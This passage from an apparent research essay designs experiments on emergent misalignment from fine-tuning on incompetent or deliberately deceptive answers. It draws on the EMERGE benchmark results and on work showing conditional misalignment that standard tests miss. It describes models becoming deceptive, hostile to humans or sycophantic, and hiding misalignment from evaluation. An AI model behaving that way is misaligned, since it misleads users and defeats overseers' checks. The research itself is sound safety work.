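However, that pattern has a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning tends to change a model more when the training answer was initially improbable. A mistake on an easy question and a brilliant answer to a hard one are both improbable, so both should have large effects even if the model represents nothing about the author.

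The experiment again has to separate rarity from diagnosticity. A sixth dataset could contain correct and honest answers in a strange style, for instance with every sentence written as a question. Like a student's humming during an exam, the style would be improbable but would not be evidence about ability or honesty. If training on these answers changed performance on other subjects as much as training on the mistakes did, the cause would be surprise, or the general weakening of the assistant's character that Tagade and colleagues suspect.

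The starting model needs to be able to get either better or worse, because an assistant that is already very able can hardly show a positivity effect. One could train a model on equal numbers of strong and weak answers in many subjects until it gave good answers about half the time, and then use a copy of it for each dataset. Training in either direction would then return the model to something it had recently done, which avoids the one-sidedness of the password experiment. Such a model may not resemble an undecided observer, so it would be sensible to repeat the test on a base model and on an ordinary assistant.

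### Marking errors as honest mistakes

An incompetent answer is useful in this experiment only if the model doesn't treat it as a lie. The researcher could write two versions of each wrong answer, both ending in the same recommendation. In the honest version, the author shows the working and makes a common mistake. In the deliberate version, the author works out the right answer in a private note and then gives the customer the wrong one.

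Real misconceptions would be a good source of honest errors. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models particular mathematical misconceptions, including how to solve problems as a student with that misconception would. The models also became less accurate on problems where the misconception doesn't apply. So incompetence spread within mathematics, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would spread to other subjects. Adding correct examples to the training data largely restored accuracy on those other problems, and the models still made the mistake where the misconception applied.

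The same experiment gives another reason not to equate the number of examples with how much the models learned. The models needed 2,000 correct examples of each type of problem to reach 90% accuracy, but they learned many of the misconceptions from far fewer examples and needed many more to learn some others.

If the mimicry account is right, training on honest mistakes should make the model less skilled on other subjects without making it much more harmful, while training on deliberate mistakes should make it more harmful. If misalignment instead comes from conflict with the model's knowledge, both kinds of mistakes should cause it as long as the model still knows the right answer.

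The working in an honest answer might also reduce the conflict by persuading the model that the mistake is correct. The researcher would therefore have to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still represents the truth, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did, and compare models that represent it equally strongly. Their results already suggest that the two explanations could be separated. Misalignment rose more slowly with the model's remaining belief in the truth when they presented a falsehood as part of a coherent world than when they simply instructed a model to assert the falsehood. Belief was evidently not the only factor, and the apparent honesty of the answers may have been another.

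But one result in the same study is hard to reconcile with the persona account. The two kinds of data led to different amounts of misalignment, yet they looked alike on all eight *persona vectors*, directions in the original model's activations that represent traits such as dishonesty and evil. If the training data changed the model by implying a worse character, one might expect the two kinds of data to differ on these vectors, though the vectors may be too crude to show the difference.

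The signs of honesty should be in the answer, not in the customer's request, because the model might otherwise misbehave only on similar requests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how easily a test can miss such behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions when given an instruction that resembled the original coding data. A test of breadth therefore needs some prompts that resemble the training data and some that don't.

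### How to measure the spread

EMERGE provides most of what this experiment needs. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. A model trained on bad legal advice is not tested on legal questions, and EMERGE excludes a behavior if fewer than 100 of its items remain after this filtering.

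Two language models grade the answers, and incoherent answers don't count. The developers then compare each fine-tuned model with the model it came from. If *r* is the rate of a bad behavior before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterward, the *scaled shift* is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

The shift is the increase in how often the model behaves badly, as a fraction of the largest increase possible. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now always behaves badly.

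Scaling can change which effect looks larger. In Ministral-3-14B, the average rate of deception rose by 27 percentage points and the average rate of hostility to humans rose by 46. But the model was already deceptive in 58% of its answers and almost never hostile, so the scaled shift was larger for deception (0.64) than for hostility (0.46).

The same thing could reverse the result of an experiment on competence. Suppose a model gives good answers to 80% of questions on subjects outside its training data. Competent training raises this to 90%, and incompetent training lowers it to 56%. (These numbers are invented.)

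| Measure | Competent training | Incompetent training | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers, before and after | 80% → 90% | 80% → 56% | |
| Raw shift | 10 points | 24 points | Incompetent |
| Share of available room | 10/20 = 0.50 | 24/80 = 0.30 | Competent |
| Change in log odds | 0.81 | 1.15 | Incompetent |

The competent model improved by half of the most it could, while the incompetent model got worse by less than a third of the most it could. The raw shift is more relevant to how many users would notice a difference, and the scaled shift corrects for a good model's limited room to improve, so neither is the single correct measure. The change in log odds, which is closest to how evidence counts in Bayes' rule, agrees with the raw shift here.

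The disagreement disappears if the model starts out right 50% of the time. Its accuracy can then rise as far as it can fall, and all three measures must give the same answer about which training had the larger effect. This is a strong practical reason to start with such a model, since the researcher's choice of scale can't change that answer.

EMERGE tests ability with multiple-choice questions, short mathematics problems and precise instructions. Finding out whether incompetence has spread would also require written answers to ordinary questions in many subjects, graded against correct ones. The eight behaviors would still be useful for checking whether a model that gives wrong answers has become malicious.

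Asking the fine-tuned model how able or honest it is may not produce a reliable answer. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, some models that behaved harmfully after fine-tuning on various kinds of bad data described themselves as misaligned, but others still identified as aligned AI systems.

### What EMERGE has found, and how reliable it is

The average scaled shift over all behaviors and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The developers suspect that their fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture. A researcher studying competence should therefore check that fine-tuning can change a model at all before interpreting a null result.

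Training on bad answers produced an average shift of 0.233, compared with −0.023 for the controls. Deception was the behavior that changed most in nine of the 13 datasets. The original models had deception rates between 40% and 70%, so they could move substantially in either direction. Training on good answers reduced deception, with a shift of −0.114, while training on bad answers produced a shift of 0.429. So even when models had room to improve, good examples moved them less than bad ones, which is the direction of the negativity effect for morality.

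The results also support measuring behaviors separately. The eight questions from Betley and colleagues tracked overall misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Averaged over the models, training on wrong mathematics produced a score of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.31 in deception.

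A more serious limit is that the developers fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not the randomness of training. This randomness could matter a lot, because three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became significantly misaligned with one random seed and not with the other. Several seeds would be essential for competence, where the expected effects are smaller. Five seeds, two levels of difficulty and seven datasets (the six described above and the deliberate errors) would require 70 fine-tuning runs for each starting model. EMERGE required more than 200 runs in total.

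The grading is another weak point. Earlier work had found that misalignment rates depend heavily on the choice of judge and on the cut-off score for misalignment. In EMERGE, the two judges ranked the eight models identically, and changing the cut-offs hardly affected the ranking. But the grades may still be inaccurate, because the judges' agreement with a human annotator was only moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For deception, the behavior that changed most, it was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, although these figures rest on few answers. This is less of a problem for competence, because one can check many answers about chemistry or loans without judging whether they are misaligned.

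### Predictions

The table assumes that the starting model gives good answers half the time, the prompts are matched, the answers are equally extreme, and the changes caused by ordinary answers have been subtracted. "Honest" and "deliberate" errors have the same wrong conclusion.

| Explanation | Competent or incompetent training spreads further? | Honest or deliberate errors | Most distinctive result |
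|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry: copies human judgment | Whichever people expect to reveal more | Honest errors lower skill; deliberate errors increase harm | Changes follow people's forecasts, including their mistakes |
| Mimicry: infers correctly | Whichever is better evidence about real authors | Honest errors lower skill; deliberate errors increase harm | Changes follow how skills really go together |
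| Representational distance | No difference in how the effect fades with distance | No difference | The same test prompts change most after both kinds of training |
| Overtraining | No difference once both tasks are learned equally well | No difference at equal learning | Little spread until the task is nearly learned |
| Model priors | Depends on links learned before fine-tuning | Depends on those links | Teaching a new link between two skills creates spread |
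| Conflict with the model's knowledge | Incompetent, mainly as dishonesty or harm | No difference if the model represents the truth equally strongly | Harm rises with the model's remaining belief in the right answer |
| Surprise or a weakened assistant | Whichever answers are more unusual for the model | Depends only on how unusual each version is | Strange but correct answers have a similar effect |
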